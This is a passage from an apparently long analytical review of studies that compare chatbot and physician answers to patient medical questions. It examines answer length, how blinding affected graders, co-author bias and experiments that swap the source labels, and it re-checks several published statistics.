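Aitken was partly right. The gap seems smaller when the chatbot is compared with clinic replies, but clinicians in both studies still gave the chatbot higher scores for empathy. The evidence is limited because each study used only 10 real replies. Liu's team also chose messages that needed little extra information about the patient to answer, which should favour a chatbot.

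A German comparison, *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, also partly tested Liakata's concern about the physicians' backgrounds. Specialists in the relevant field had written the human answers to 100 questions on a public website, but the physicians who graded them still scored GPT-4 higher. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study from Hannover, however, physicians outperformed ChatGPT on real questions about drug treatment.

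### Explaining a condition and deciding on treatment

*Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study that used messages between oncologists and their own patients. The team invited 60 Chinese oncologists to share written consultations, and 17 of them provided 4,257 records. The team then gave GPT-4 the patient's messages from each record and compared its answers with the oncologist's.

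A clinician on the team sorted the consultations into 2,364 in which the patient wanted an explanation, for instance of a headache or a scan report, and 1,893 in which the patient wanted help with a treatment decision. Three oncologists checked the answers for accuracy, completeness and safety. A panel of 20 cancer patients rated completeness and trustworthiness, with two patients judging each record. Both panels also rated empathy.

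| Share of answers | Explanations: physicians | Explanations: GPT-4 | Treatment decisions: physicians | Treatment decisions: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients: at least moderately trustworthy | 77.5% | 77.6% | 93.3% | 50.7% |
| Patients: at least moderately complete | 84.3% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 64.7% |
| Patients: empathy "great" or "excellent" | 61.6% | 56.8% | 70.3% | 16.9% |
| Oncologists: empathy "great" or "excellent" | 6.4% | 76.2% | 30.2% | 47.2% |
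| Oncologists: fully accurate | 95.1% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 96.9% |

The patients trusted GPT-4's explanations as much as the physicians', but they trusted the physicians far more on treatment. (The abstract gives the count for the 50.7% as 860, but the categories in the results add up to 960, which matches the percentage.) The oncologists on the panel saw much more empathy in GPT-4's answers than the patients did, especially on treatment decisions. If only clinicians had graded the answers, the study would not have shown most of the physicians' advantage.

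The error counts published by Bai and colleagues don't support their conclusion that GPT-4 was as accurate as physicians when explaining but less accurate on treatment decisions. The oncologists found errors in 180 of GPT-4's explanations and 117 of the physicians', a difference of 2.7 percentage points. On treatment decisions they found errors in 59 and 38 answers, a difference of 1.1 points. Bai and colleagues report the larger difference as not significant (P = .39) and the smaller one as highly significant (P < .001). An ordinary chi-square test on the published counts gives about .0008 for explanations and .09 for treatment decisions, so only the difference in explanations is significant. The physicians' large lead on treatment decisions therefore comes from the patients' ratings. The oncologists judged 54 of GPT-4's treatment answers potentially harmful, against 28 of the physicians',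 but both figures are below 3%.

The contrast between explanations and treatment decisions involves the same model, physicians and panels, so it is less affected by other differences than a comparison between separate studies. It still doesn't isolate medical skill, because the physicians often knew more about the patients than GPT-4 did. Patients who write to their own oncologist tend not to repeat their history. If one of them reports nausea, the oncologist will think of the chemotherapy, while a chatbot without that information may suggest a change of diet. GPT-4 also had no chance to ask questions.

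These conditions were unequal, unlike those Cristianini praised, but they are closer to ordinary care, where a doctor's knowledge of the patient is part of the care. A chatbot with access to the full record might close some of the gap. The oncologists averaged only 5.2 years' experience, and the less experienced ones made most of the errors, so a more senior group might have done better still. They also supplied their own records, and some may have left out consultations they were less proud of.

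### Newer models on the same forum

All of these teams changed the physicians' side of the comparison and used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) returned to r/AskDocs with newer models to try out OMNI, a scoring guide for AI-generated health content. In June 2025 they collected the forum's 50 most recent health questions, each with the most upvoted reply from a user tagged as a physician. In August they put the questions to GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded.

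Four medical practitioners rated all 150 answers in ten areas, including accuracy, safety, completeness and empathy. They used a four-point scale, with no neutral option, to show how far they agreed that an answer met the standard in each area. For Gemini, more than 90% of ratings were favourable in nine of the ten areas. For GPT-5, this was true in seven areas, all except empathy, references and recognising uncertainty. For the physicians' replies, at least 45% of ratings were unfavourable in nine areas. The physicians did significantly worse than the models in every area except references, where the results were similar.

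Three years after the 2023 study, Cornelisse and colleagues, who used the same forum, adopted the critics' position. They said they had included the physicians' replies as examples of what the public can find online, not as benchmarks of physician performance or formal care.

The study used the same forum as in 2023 but a different scoring method. Under the OMNI rules, graders first imagine an expert's answer, then start from "strongly disagree" and move up only if the answer avoids the faults listed for each level. Those faults include leaving out follow-up steps, uncertainties and sources, so a correct two-sentence reply can score badly just because it is short. As in 2023, the graders were also investigators on the study. They did not know which AI model had written an answer, but the team kept the original formatting, and the paper doesn't say whether the physicians' replies were disguised.

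Other differences could have helped the physicians. Ayers's team took the first physician's reply to each question, while Cornelisse's team took the highest-voted one. Physicians on the forum in 2025 could also have used a chatbot to help write their replies, which was impossible in October 2022. The models' lead persists on this forum with new questions, graders and models, but too much changed between the two studies to tell whether it has grown.

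GPT-3.5 could only match a carefully edited handbook, so comparing the latest models with one would be more informative. The closest study so far is probably Guo and colleagues', in which the newer chatbot scored higher overall than the diabetes specialists. The even split that Yan's team found in 2023 may therefore reflect the abilities of GPT-3.5 as much as what good medical writing can achieve.

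## How much of the preference came from longer answers

ChatGPT's answers in the 2023 study averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. The middle half of ChatGPT's answers ran from 168 to 245 words, while three-quarters of the physicians' had no more than about 62, so the graders were nearly always comparing a long answer with a short one. Length probably explains a good part of ChatGPT's lead, particularly on quality, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because chatbots mostly stayed ahead when later teams made them write less.

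Mirella Lapata, a professor of natural language processing at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that without controlling for length, nobody could be sure whether the graders had judged content or style, such as "verbose and flowery discourse". Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, found the gap unsurprising. Chatbots of this kind tend to be wordy, which may come partly from training on people's ratings, and physicians usually answer under time pressure. Ayers and colleagues conceded that the graders might have mistaken extra length for empathy.

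Whether this is a flaw depends on what the comparison is for. Someone choosing which answer they would rather receive has no reason to ignore length. A longer answer can explain how to rinse an eye instead of only saying that it needs rinsing, and a chatbot can write one in seconds. But someone who wants to know whether ChatGPT answers medical questions better than a physician needs to compare answers of similar length, because a physician who knows just as much can be rated lower for writing less.

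### The physicians' longest replies

Ayers's team did run one check on length, by repeating the comparison for the longer physician replies alone.

| Physician replies included | ChatGPT's preference rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.6% | 75.0% to 81.8% |
| Longer than the median | 71.4% | 66.3% to 76.9% |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% | 54.0% to 69.3% |

The longer replies also scored higher for quality and empathy, though still below ChatGPT's answers.

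The rows overlap because the longer half includes the longest quarter. Without the overlap, the preference rate is about 86% for the shorter half of the replies, 81% for the next quarter and 62% for the longest quarter. Most of the drop is therefore among replies of more than about 62 words.

James Davenport took the falling rate as a sign that ChatGPT might not win a comparison at equal length. (He gave the last figure as 60.2%, but the paper has 62.0%.) That remains possible, because even the longest quarter of physician replies was much shorter than ChatGPT's. Physician replies averaged 52 words overall, so even if the other three quarters were as short as the published figures allow, the longest quarter could not have averaged more than about 175 words. An average of 120 to 140 is more likely. The interval around 62.0% is a little too narrow. With the earlier correction for three graders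 per question, and a correlation of 0.3, it would run from about 52% to 72%.

But longer physician replies probably differ from short ones in more than length, so extending the trend to 211 words doesn't show that ChatGPT's lead would disappear. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) reprinted an exchange from the 2023 study in which the physician wrote about 300 words and ChatGPT about 260. The poster, aged 28, might have had an undiagnosed narrowing of the aorta and had read that people who aren't treated in infancy live to 35 on average. The physician sympathised, explained that the figure was for people who are never treated, listed the complications that cause the deaths and said the poster had most likely developed none of them. ChatGPT also sympathised, but mostly described the condition and advised the poster to follow the cardiologist's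 recommendations.

If graders liked long physician replies, length would be only one of the reasons. Physicians may write more when they know the subject well or when the poster sounds frightened, and either could improve the reply.

In the six exchanges printed in the 2023 paper, graders didn't simply prefer longer answers either. The shortest physician reply, at 17 words, suggested an infected cyst near the tailbone and told the poster to see a primary care provider or go to urgent care. One of the three graders preferred it to ChatGPT's answer. Two other physicians wrote more than 50 words each, and no grader preferred their replies.

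### Cancer questions with a word limit

To measure the effect of length, researchers have to change the length of the answers. Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, came closest to repeating the 2023 study with that change. They randomly selected 200 cancer questions posted on r/AskDocs between January 2018 and May 2023, along with verified physicians' replies. The replies averaged 125 words, more than twice as long as in the 2023 study. The team put each question to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and told each chatbot to keep to the physicians' average length.

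Six specialists in radiation oncology, medical oncology and palliative care graded the answers, which were unlabelled and in random order. Three of them scored each answer from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("very good"), and the team averaged their scores. The abstract attributes the physicians' replies to six oncologists, but the six were the graders.

| Mean | Physicians | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
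| Words | 125 | 136 | 140 | 198 |
| Overall quality | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.52 | 3.56 |
| Completeness | 2.89 | 3.21 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Overall empathy | 2.43 | 3.17 | 3.28 | 3.62 |
| Readability, as rated by the specialists | 3.07 | 3.42 | 3.77 | 3.79 |

All three chatbots scored significantly higher than the physicians on every rating in the table. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 roughly kept to the word limit, but Claude routinely exceeded it by 60 to 70 words. The abstract highlights Claude as the best performer, so the paper's most prominent results, leads of 0.56 for quality and 1.19 for empathy, come from the chatbot that didn't keep to the limit.

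Claude's answers averaged 58 more words than GPT-4's and scored almost the same for quality, but 0.34 points higher for empathy. Graders may have taken length for warmth, but other differences between the models could also explain the gap. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote nearly the same amount, so length can't explain why GPT-4's lead over the physicians in quality was about twice as large (0.52 against 0.25).

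GPT-3.5 is the best guide to what happened to the 2023 result, because Ayers's team used it too.

| GPT-3.5 against forum physicians | 2023 study | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mean words, physicians and GPT-3.5 | 52 and 211 | 125 and 136 |
| Quality, physicians and GPT-3.5 | 3.26 and 4.13 | 3.00 and 3.25 |
| GPT-3.5's lead in quality | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Empathy, physicians and GPT-3.5 | 2.15 and 3.65 | 2.43 and 3.17 |
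| GPT-3.5's lead in empathy | 1.50 | 0.74 |

The chatbot's lead over physicians shrank by about 70% in quality and by about half in empathy. It also shrank relative to the spread of the scores. The published intervals imply standardized mean differences of about 0.4 for quality and 1.2 for empathy, compared with 1.3 and 1.9 in 2023.

Most of the change came from lower scores for GPT-3.5, whereas in Yan's handbook comparison it came from higher scores for the physicians. GPT-3.5's quality score was 0.88 points lower than in 2023, and the physicians' score was 0.26 points lower. This is roughly what one would expect if the graders were slightly stricter and the chatbot's answers were worse, or looked worse, because they had been shortened.

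Length probably does not explain the whole reduction, because other things changed too. The questions were all about cancer, and the graders were cancer specialists, who may have been harder to impress with general advice. They also rated answers from GPT-4 and Claude, which may have made GPT-3.5's answers look worse by comparison. The empathy scale now ran from "very poor" to "very good" instead of "not empathetic" to "very empathetic". Chen's team also used a later release of GPT-3.5, and some of the physicians' replies date from after ChatGPT's launch, so a few of those physicians could have had help from a chatbot. The graders did not choose between answers, so the study has no preference rate to compare with the 78.6%.

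The word limit may also have controlled for length less strictly than the averages suggest. The published interval for the physicians' mean length implies a standard deviation of at least 80 words, compared with about 20 for GPT-3.5. With an average of only 125 words, a spread that wide usually means many short replies and a few very long ones, so the chatbot's answer was probably still longer in a typical pair. A stricter test would match the length of each chatbot answer to that of the physician's reply it was compared with.

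### Shorter answers in other settings

Kaur's team set a much tighter length limit for GPT-3.5 and still found it ahead of clinicians on empathy. *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions* (2024) describes a similar test at the Mayo Clinic, using messages from men who had had surgery for prostate cancer. The researchers first set no length limit for GPT-4, but its answers were much longer than the physicians', so they set a limit of 100 words. GPT-4's answers then averaged 104 words, and the physicians' averaged 78.

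Three patients who had had the same operation compared answers from GPT-4 and physicians to 70 messages without knowing who had written each answer. By majority vote, they judged GPT-4's answer more empathetic in 73% of cases. However, they agreed with one another slightly less often than chance would predict, and GPT-4, unlike the physicians, had been instructed to be empathetic.

In one of the printed examples, the patients found the physician's shorter reply more empathetic. In 27 words, the physician told a man that his sleeping pill could be contributing to his priapism (a prolonged erection) and that he should stop taking it. GPT-4's reply was about twice as long. It was about improving his sleep and promised to work with him on a solution, but did not mention the priapism.

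*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used human answers that were already long. Licensed social workers at CancerCare, a support organisation, had answered 25 questions about cancer treatment and side effects in an average of 237 words. The researchers told three models to write answers of about the same length, and three cancer physicians rated all the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 4.13, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.91, Meta's Llama 3.1 3.57 and the social workers 3.20.

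These models still led even though the human answers were longer than ChatGPT's had been in 2023. But the social workers were trained to give support and general guidance, and the researchers chose questions that call for medical expertise. The result weakens the idea that people lose only because they write too little, but it isn't direct evidence about physicians who write 237 words.

The most direct way to test the effect of length is to have the same chatbot answer each question twice, once in full and once briefly. Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions*, did this with ten questions that patients had sent through a clinic's record system. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each answered both ways, and plastic surgeons and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, wrote their own answers. Medical students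 rated the chatbot answers, full and brief combined, an average of 2.9 for empathy and the providers' answers 2.0, a significant difference.

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a meta-analysis of empathy ratings by Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026), reports that the chatbot's lead in empathy in the study was not significant for the brief answers alone (P = .125). An earlier conference abstract by Soroudi's team reports a significant lead for the brief answers, 2.875 to 2.013 (P < .001). This conflict weakens what would otherwise be the clearest sign that shortening a chatbot's answers lowers their empathy ratings. The abstract gives exactly the same averages and spreads for all the chatbot answers combined, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

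Even if the meta-analysis has the right figure, the study was too small to show that the lead had disappeared. The abstract lists 80 answers in all, which suggests that 20 brief answers were compared with 40 from providers. With those sample sizes and the published spread of scores, a lead of about a third of a point would produce a P value of .125. The brief answers did not appear to lose accuracy, averaging 4.6 compared with 4.3 for the providers' answers.

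Howcroft and colleagues also cite the 2023 study as evidence that limiting the length of a chatbot's answers lowers its perceived empathy, but Ayers's team never limited the length of ChatGPT's answers. They only analyzed physicians' longer replies separately.

### Whether extra words raise the scores

Another approach is to leave the lengths unchanged and check whether longer answers get better ratings. Yong, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution*, did this with 19 complaints emailed to the National University Hospital in Singapore. GPT-4 wrote a reply to each, with a limit of 250 words, or 350 for complex cases. Its replies averaged 238 words, and the hospital's patient relations staff's actual replies averaged 76. The 188 raters, 115 of whom worked in health care, scored both replies for quality and empathy on ten-point scales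 without knowing which was which. GPT-4's median was 8 on both measures, while the staff's was 5 for quality and 4 for empathy. Depending on the complaint, 79% to 97% of raters preferred GPT-4's reply.

Across all the replies, each additional word was associated with an extra 0.017 points for quality and 0.019 for empathy. Over the average gap of 162 words, that comes to about three points on each measure, close to the whole difference in scores. But nearly all the long replies were GPT-4's, so this estimate also includes the effect of anything else that GPT-4 did better.

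When Yong's team analyzed the two groups separately, longer replies from staff scored higher, but GPT-4's scores did not depend on length. The team also ran a mediation analysis, which splits the difference between staff and GPT-4 scores into a part attributed to word count and a remainder. Word count accounted for 0.77 points of the difference in quality, or about a quarter of the three-point gap between the medians. That share is uncertain because the analysis cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of whatever else a longer reply contains.

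One 195-word staff reply scored higher than the other staff replies but lower than six GPT-4 replies of similar length. This is about the closest thing to a fair comparison in the study, but it includes only one human reply.

Two replies printed in the paper show what the extra words can consist of. A patient had complained about a rude employee at a clinic counter. Both replies apologised and said that the clinic had counselled the employee, would monitor her and would consider the complaint in her yearly review. The staff member's reply was about 90 words long and GPT-4's was more than 200. Much of GPT-4's extra text was courtesy, such as an assurance that the patient's voice had "initiated change", but it also acknowledged the patient's praise for two other employees, which the human reply overlooked. The study included two complaints about disrespect like this one, and about 80% of raters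 preferred GPT-4's reply in each. This fits Lapata's worry about style, although replies to complaints aren't medical advice, and courtesy is a large part of their purpose.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, found a similar pattern with medical questions. They took 59 real messages to clinicians at Stanford and had 30 members of the public rate their satisfaction with the clinicians' replies and with answers from a GPT model. The model's answers averaged 1,471 characters and scored 3.96 out of 5, while the clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and scored 3.05. Satisfaction rose with the length of the clinicians' replies (a standardized coefficient of 0.23, P = .002) but not significantly with the length of the model's answers (0.10, P = .16).

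Yong and colleagues suggested that a good reply has a minimum length, beyond which further words add little. If so, many of the physicians' replies in the 2023 study were too short, and ChatGPT could have cut its answers considerably without losing much. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. The two coefficients in Kim and colleagues' study are not clearly different, because the gap between them, 0.13, is only slightly larger than its standard error. In Yong's study, GPT-4's replies were all fairly long and scored near the top of the scale, so length could make little difference to the ratings. In Chen's study, longer answers from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did get higher quality ratings, even though the word limit kept their lengths within a narrow range.

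### Brevity as a sign of hurry

Readers may also prefer longer answers because short ones seem rushed. In a study by Ruben and colleagues, trained research assistants coded 65 of the 2023 exchanges for 13 features without being told who had written the answers. The largest difference was in how hurried the writer seemed, with physicians averaging 2.42 on a scale from 1 to 3 and ChatGPT averaging 1.11.

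The team also asked 1,454 members of the public to rate the answers. ChatGPT led on empathy again, but by 0.65 points, compared with 1.50 among the five clinicians in 2023. The gap may have been smaller because each participant read only one answer, whereas the clinicians saw a short reply beside a long one, which may have made the short reply look worse. It could also have been smaller because the participants were laypeople.

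Some physicians' replies are short because they are the start of a conversation, so comparing only first replies favours whoever tries to answer everything at once. Ruben and colleagues found that 12 of the 195 physicians in the 2023 study had replied by asking for more information. The more recent *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* also found that physicians often opened with a series of questions, while chatbots wrote long lists of possible explanations and only occasionally asked for clarification.

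As at Vanderbilt, physicians' replies to their own patients were short in the 163 exchanges described in *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), averaging 66 words. Lengthening physicians' replies to match ChatGPT's would therefore make the comparison fairer but less like ordinary practice.

Patients seem to want answers longer than the physicians' but shorter than the chatbot's. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, patients rated the length of answers from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal. The physicians' answers averaged 2.4, somewhat too short, and the chatbot's averaged 3.4, slightly too long. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people using an experimental health chatbot said they valued long and comprehensive answers, but they tended to skim them for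 the parts they needed. In the Hannover study of drug questions, the physicians scored higher even though ChatGPT's answers were longer.

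## Who graded the answers and whether they could tell which was the chatbot

All five graders in the 2023 study were authors of the paper. They could probably tell in most cases which answer came from the chatbot, because a long, orderly answer next to a two-line reply can reveal the source. This could have let them favour a result they hoped for, knowingly or not. However, people with no part in the research have since rated the same exchanges and similar ones, and they also favoured the chatbot, so the graders' authorship is unlikely to explain the main result.

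### Graders who were also authors

Four of the graders were physicians: Dennis Faix, Aaron Goodman, Michael Hogarth and Davey Smith. The fifth, Jessica Kelley, was a nurse practitioner at Human Longevity, a San Diego company. Each grader judged an average of 117 pairs of answers.

Some of the graders had other roles in the study. Faix and Smith helped design it, Faix worked on the statistical analysis, and Smith obtained the funding and helped supervise the project. Kelley and Smith helped draft the paper. Ayers and colleagues did not credit Kelley, Goodman or Hogarth with any part in the design.

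A paper attracts more attention if the chatbot beats physicians than if it loses, and its authors benefit from that attention. The graders also presumably knew that the team was interested in using chatbots to draft replies. Two of them praised ChatGPT in the Qualcomm Institute announcement. Goodman made the remark about prescribing it to his inbox, and Kelley said its messages were "nuanced and accurate" and often covered more of the patient's question than the physicians' did. But they said this after the results were in, so their praise does not show what they hoped for beforehand. Reading more than a hundred of ChatGPT's answers may have won them over.

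Ayers and colleagues conceded that using co-authors as graders could have biased the assessments. They added that the graders did not know the source of each answer and had not seen any early results.

The paper's disclosure statement lists few interests that bear directly on chatbots. Among the graders, Hogarth had the closest one, as an adviser to LifeLink, a health care chatbot company. Goodman reported fees from Seattle Genetics. Smith reported stock options in Linear Therapies and fees from nine other companies, including Bayer and the test maker Lucira. Kelley and Faix reported nothing.

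Several authors who did not grade had ties to data and technology companies. Ayers owned equity in two data analytics companies, Good Analytics and Health Watcher, and had been chief executive of Good Analytics until 2018. Mark Dredze also owned part of Good Analytics, and Eric Leas received fees from it during the study. Longhurst advised Doximity, an online network for physicians, and held equity in it. None of the authors disclosed a connection with OpenAI.

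Graders in this field are often co-authors, as they were in Chen's cancer study and in the bowel disease study, which used three specialists. The Hannover team, which studied drug questions in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, defended the practice. They said they needed graders with particular levels of expertise and thought it would have been misleading to leave people who contributed so much off the author list. That is a fair reason to make a grader an author, but it applies less well to someone who designed the study and then graded the answers, as Faix and Smith did.

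### What the blinding left in place

Ayers's team hid the writers' names and deleted telltale phrases, but did not change the length or style of the answers. James Davenport told the Science Media Centre that the blinding was "probably formally true", but that length and style "surely made it obvious in practice".

Graders could have identified ChatGPT's answer in most pairs by length alone. ChatGPT's answers were 159 words longer on average, and the published test statistic implies that this difference had a standard deviation of about 87 words (159 × √195 / 25.4), which puts the average about 1.8 standard deviations above zero. If the differences followed a normal curve, a grader who always guessed that the longer answer was ChatGPT's would have been right about 97% of the time. That figure is rough because a few physicians wrote very long replies.

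The style was distinctive too. The word "important" appears in all six of the ChatGPT answers printed in the paper, applied to steps such as rinsing the eye or seeing a health care provider, and in none of the six physicians' replies. The physicians tended to write in clipped phrases, such as "Not an emergency." The long physician reply about a narrowed aorta, which Ruben and colleagues reprinted, begins "Hi OP" (forum shorthand for "original poster"), a greeting ChatGPT would have been unlikely to use.

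The graders had less practice at spotting a chatbot than people have now, because the grading took place within three months of ChatGPT's release. The team collected ChatGPT's answers in late December 2022, and the journal accepted the paper on 28 February 2023. Most clinicians would not yet have known how ChatGPT tended to write, but the graders were members of the team studying it and had more reason than most to have tried it.

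The team did not test whether the graders could guess the source of each answer, though one extra question after each pair would have been enough to do so. As a result, there is no direct measure of how well the blinding worked.

### How well readers guess the source

Two other studies from 2023 did ask people to guess, and in both, readers did only somewhat better than chance. For *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) took ten questions patients had sent to one of the researchers through the electronic health record. In January 2023 they had ChatGPT answer each question in about as many words as the human reply. They corrected typing errors in the human replies and removed ChatGPT's advice to consult the patient's own provider.

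Members of the American public then saw one answer to each of ten questions, five from ChatGPT and five from the human. They knew about the even split and were paid $2, plus up to $3 for correct guesses. The 392 people in the analysis identified 65.5% of ChatGPT's answers and 65.1% of the human ones, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The success rate ranged from 49% to 86% across questions.

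In the example Nov and colleagues printed, a patient asked how to lower blood sugar close to the diabetic range. The human's answer was about 130 words long and ChatGPT's about 150, and both recommended exercise, a better diet and attention to weight. The human wrote in loose, run-on sentences and mentioned group classes at the YMCA. ChatGPT gave a target of 30 minutes of activity a day and suggested seeing a dietitian. The answers were so similar in length that a reader had only small clues like these to tell which was ChatGPT's.

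Bernstein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Ophthalmologist and Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, tested whether ophthalmologists could tell ChatGPT's answers from those written by ophthalmologists. They drew 200 questions from the online Eye Care Forum, where ophthalmologists affiliated with the American Academy of Ophthalmology had answered patients between 2007 and 2016. They told ChatGPT to answer as a human, be empathetic and not reveal that it was an AI. Its answers had a median length of 129 words, compared with about 78 for the ophthalmologists' answers. Eight ophthalmologists each read one answer per question, without seeing the other, and judged who had written it. They were right 61.3% of the time on average, with individual scores from 45% to 74%.

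The paper appears to contain a labelling error that makes the panel look less accurate than it was. Bernstein and colleagues report that the panel marked 40.0% of the human answers and 36.4% of the chatbot's as "definitely" written by AI. But the counts in their table give an accuracy of 57.2%, not the published 61.3%. Swapping the rows for "definitely human" and "definitely AI" gives exactly 61.3%, and also reproduces the published ratio of 1.72 between how often the panel attributed chatbot answers and human answers to AI. If the rows are indeed the wrong way round, the panel recognised 68% of the human answers and 54% of the chatbot's, and marked 36% of the chatbot's answers as "definitely" human.

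All eight panel members were authors of the paper, as in the 2023 study, but they did not rate the chatbot significantly higher. They found incorrect or inappropriate material in 22.6% of its answers and 24.6% of the ophthalmologists', and thought that 13.5% and 16.0%, respectively, could cause harm. ChatGPT wrongly told one patient that removing a cataract can make the eye smaller. The panel did not rate empathy or choose between answers, so the study has no figure directly comparable to the 78.6% preference for the chatbot in the 2023 study.

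The graders in the 2023 study had an easier task than the readers in either of these experiments, because they saw both answers at once and knew that one of each pair came from ChatGPT. Signal detection theory, a standard model from psychology, estimates how much this helps. If readers classify single answers correctly with probability p and don't lean towards either source, their expected accuracy with pairs is Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(p)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. By this formula, the 65% in Nov and colleagues' study becomes 71%, and the 61% in Bernstein and colleagues' study becomes 66%.

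Those figures still come from tests in which researchers matched the answers for length or told ChatGPT to write like a person. Ayers's team did neither. Like the graders in that study, the Hannover graders compared GPT-3.5's answers side by side with much shorter ones from physicians, and they identified between 98.6% and 100% of the chatbot's answers. In *Doctor AI?*, a small pilot study of questions from older patients, one rater identified the AI's answer to four out of five questions because of superfluous information and language that clinicians don't typically use. The 2023 graders' accuracy was probably closer to the Hannover figure than to 65%, although the Hannover graders worked later, when chatbots were more familiar.

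### Which way the bias could run

Recognising the chatbot changes a rating only if the grader feels differently about chatbots and physicians and lets that feeling affect the score. Graders who wanted help answering patient messages might have rated ChatGPT generously. Others might have marked it down out of loyalty to their profession or distrust of medical advice from software.

The Hannover graders were also co-authors, and they preferred the physicians' answers in at least 97% of cases. The researchers warned that these graders might have been biased against AI. Their study and the 2023 study therefore have the same weakness but opposite results. The answers themselves may well account for most of the difference, since the Hannover questions came from health professionals and were about complex drug treatment. Still, weak blinding does not necessarily help the chatbot.

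The 78.6% figure from the 2023 study is therefore less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval does not allow for bias. Impartial readers might prefer the chatbot's answers more or less often than that. Finding out requires either graders with no stake in the result or some control over what graders believe about the source, and later studies have tried both.

### Physicians from outside the team

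Brooks and colleagues, in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses* (2026), recruited physicians from several continents to judge new exchanges from r/AskDocs. In the spring of 2025, each physician read three questions and ranked three unsigned answers to each by how accurate and responsive they were. One answer came from a verified physician on the forum, one from GPT-4 and one from Meta AI.

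GPT-4's answer ranked above the physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons, or 78.7%. This is almost exactly the 2023 figure, but the closeness is partly luck, since the 95% interval is about 72% to 85% even before allowing for each physician rater making several comparisons. The models were also newer, and the researchers chose recent, highly rated forum replies, which should have helped the physicians' answers.

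Brooks and colleagues recruited the 52 physicians through professional networks and asked them to pass the invitation on, so they were not a random sample. More than half had practised for less than five years, but the nine with more than 15 years' experience also ranked GPT-4 ahead, with an average rank of 1.75 against 2.62 for the forum physicians (1 is best). The invitation mentioned a comparison between physicians and AI, so these physicians may have been trying to spot the AI too. But they had not designed the study and were not named on the paper, so clinicians who are not authors can favour a chatbot by about four to one.

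### The same exchanges with true and false labels

Ruben and colleagues ran the strongest test of the problem, because they used answers from the 2023 study and controlled what readers believed about them. They set aside the 12 exchanges in which the physician had only asked for more information, then drew 65 at random from the rest. The sample was similar to the full set in length and original ratings.

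The participants were American adults recruited through two websites, Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Each read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient and rated the answer from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very") for empathy, quality and three other traits. Either ChatGPT or a physician had written the answer, and the researchers told each participant that it came from a chatbot or from a physician, regardless of who had written it.

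| Mean empathy (number of participants) | Labelled "chatbot" | Labelled "physician" | Effect of "physician" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers | 3.30 (246) | 3.65 (475) | +0.35 |
| Physicians' answers | 2.33 (230) | 2.58 (503) | +0.25 |
| ChatGPT's lead | 0.97 | 1.07 | |

ChatGPT's answers scored about one point higher than the physicians' under either label. The "physician" label raised scores by about 0.3 points, roughly a third of the difference made by who actually wrote the answer. The label's effect did not differ significantly between ChatGPT's answers and the physicians'. Ratings of quality, trust, liking and overall goodness followed the same pattern. The label's effect was most consistent for trust, which rose by 0.36 points for both kinds of answer.

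The ratings in the "physician" column are the best substitute for successful blinding. The researchers had told all of these participants that a physician wrote the answer, so opinions about chatbots had little chance to affect the ratings. ChatGPT still led by 1.07 points. Some participants may have doubted the label, since the researchers checked only that they could repeat it.

The experiment also suggests what happens when readers recognise the source. With correct labels on both, ChatGPT's answers scored 3.30 and the physicians' 2.58. This lead of 0.72 was about 0.3 points smaller than when both answers had the same label. If the 2023 graders had recognised the source of every answer and felt about chatbots as these participants did, their ratings would have understated ChatGPT's lead in empathy. But they may have felt differently, because they were clinicians who had chosen to study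 ChatGPT.

The quality ratings are the best evidence that the co-authors did not inflate ChatGPT's scores by much. In the 2023 study, the co-authors rated ChatGPT 0.87 points higher than physicians on quality. Members of the public rated it 0.84 points higher under the "chatbot" label and 0.97 points higher under the "physician" label. However, the empathy lead shrank from 1.50 points to about 1. Bias among the co-authors could explain some of that drop, but so could the side-by-side format, the wording of the scales and the difference between clinicians and laypeople.

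#### Exclusions and uneven groups

Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and analysed the answers of 1,454. To be included, participants had to pass an attention check, summarise the patient's question accurately and correctly name the author stated on the label. Such checks are normal in online research, where some people click through without reading, but they removed more than 40% of the sample.

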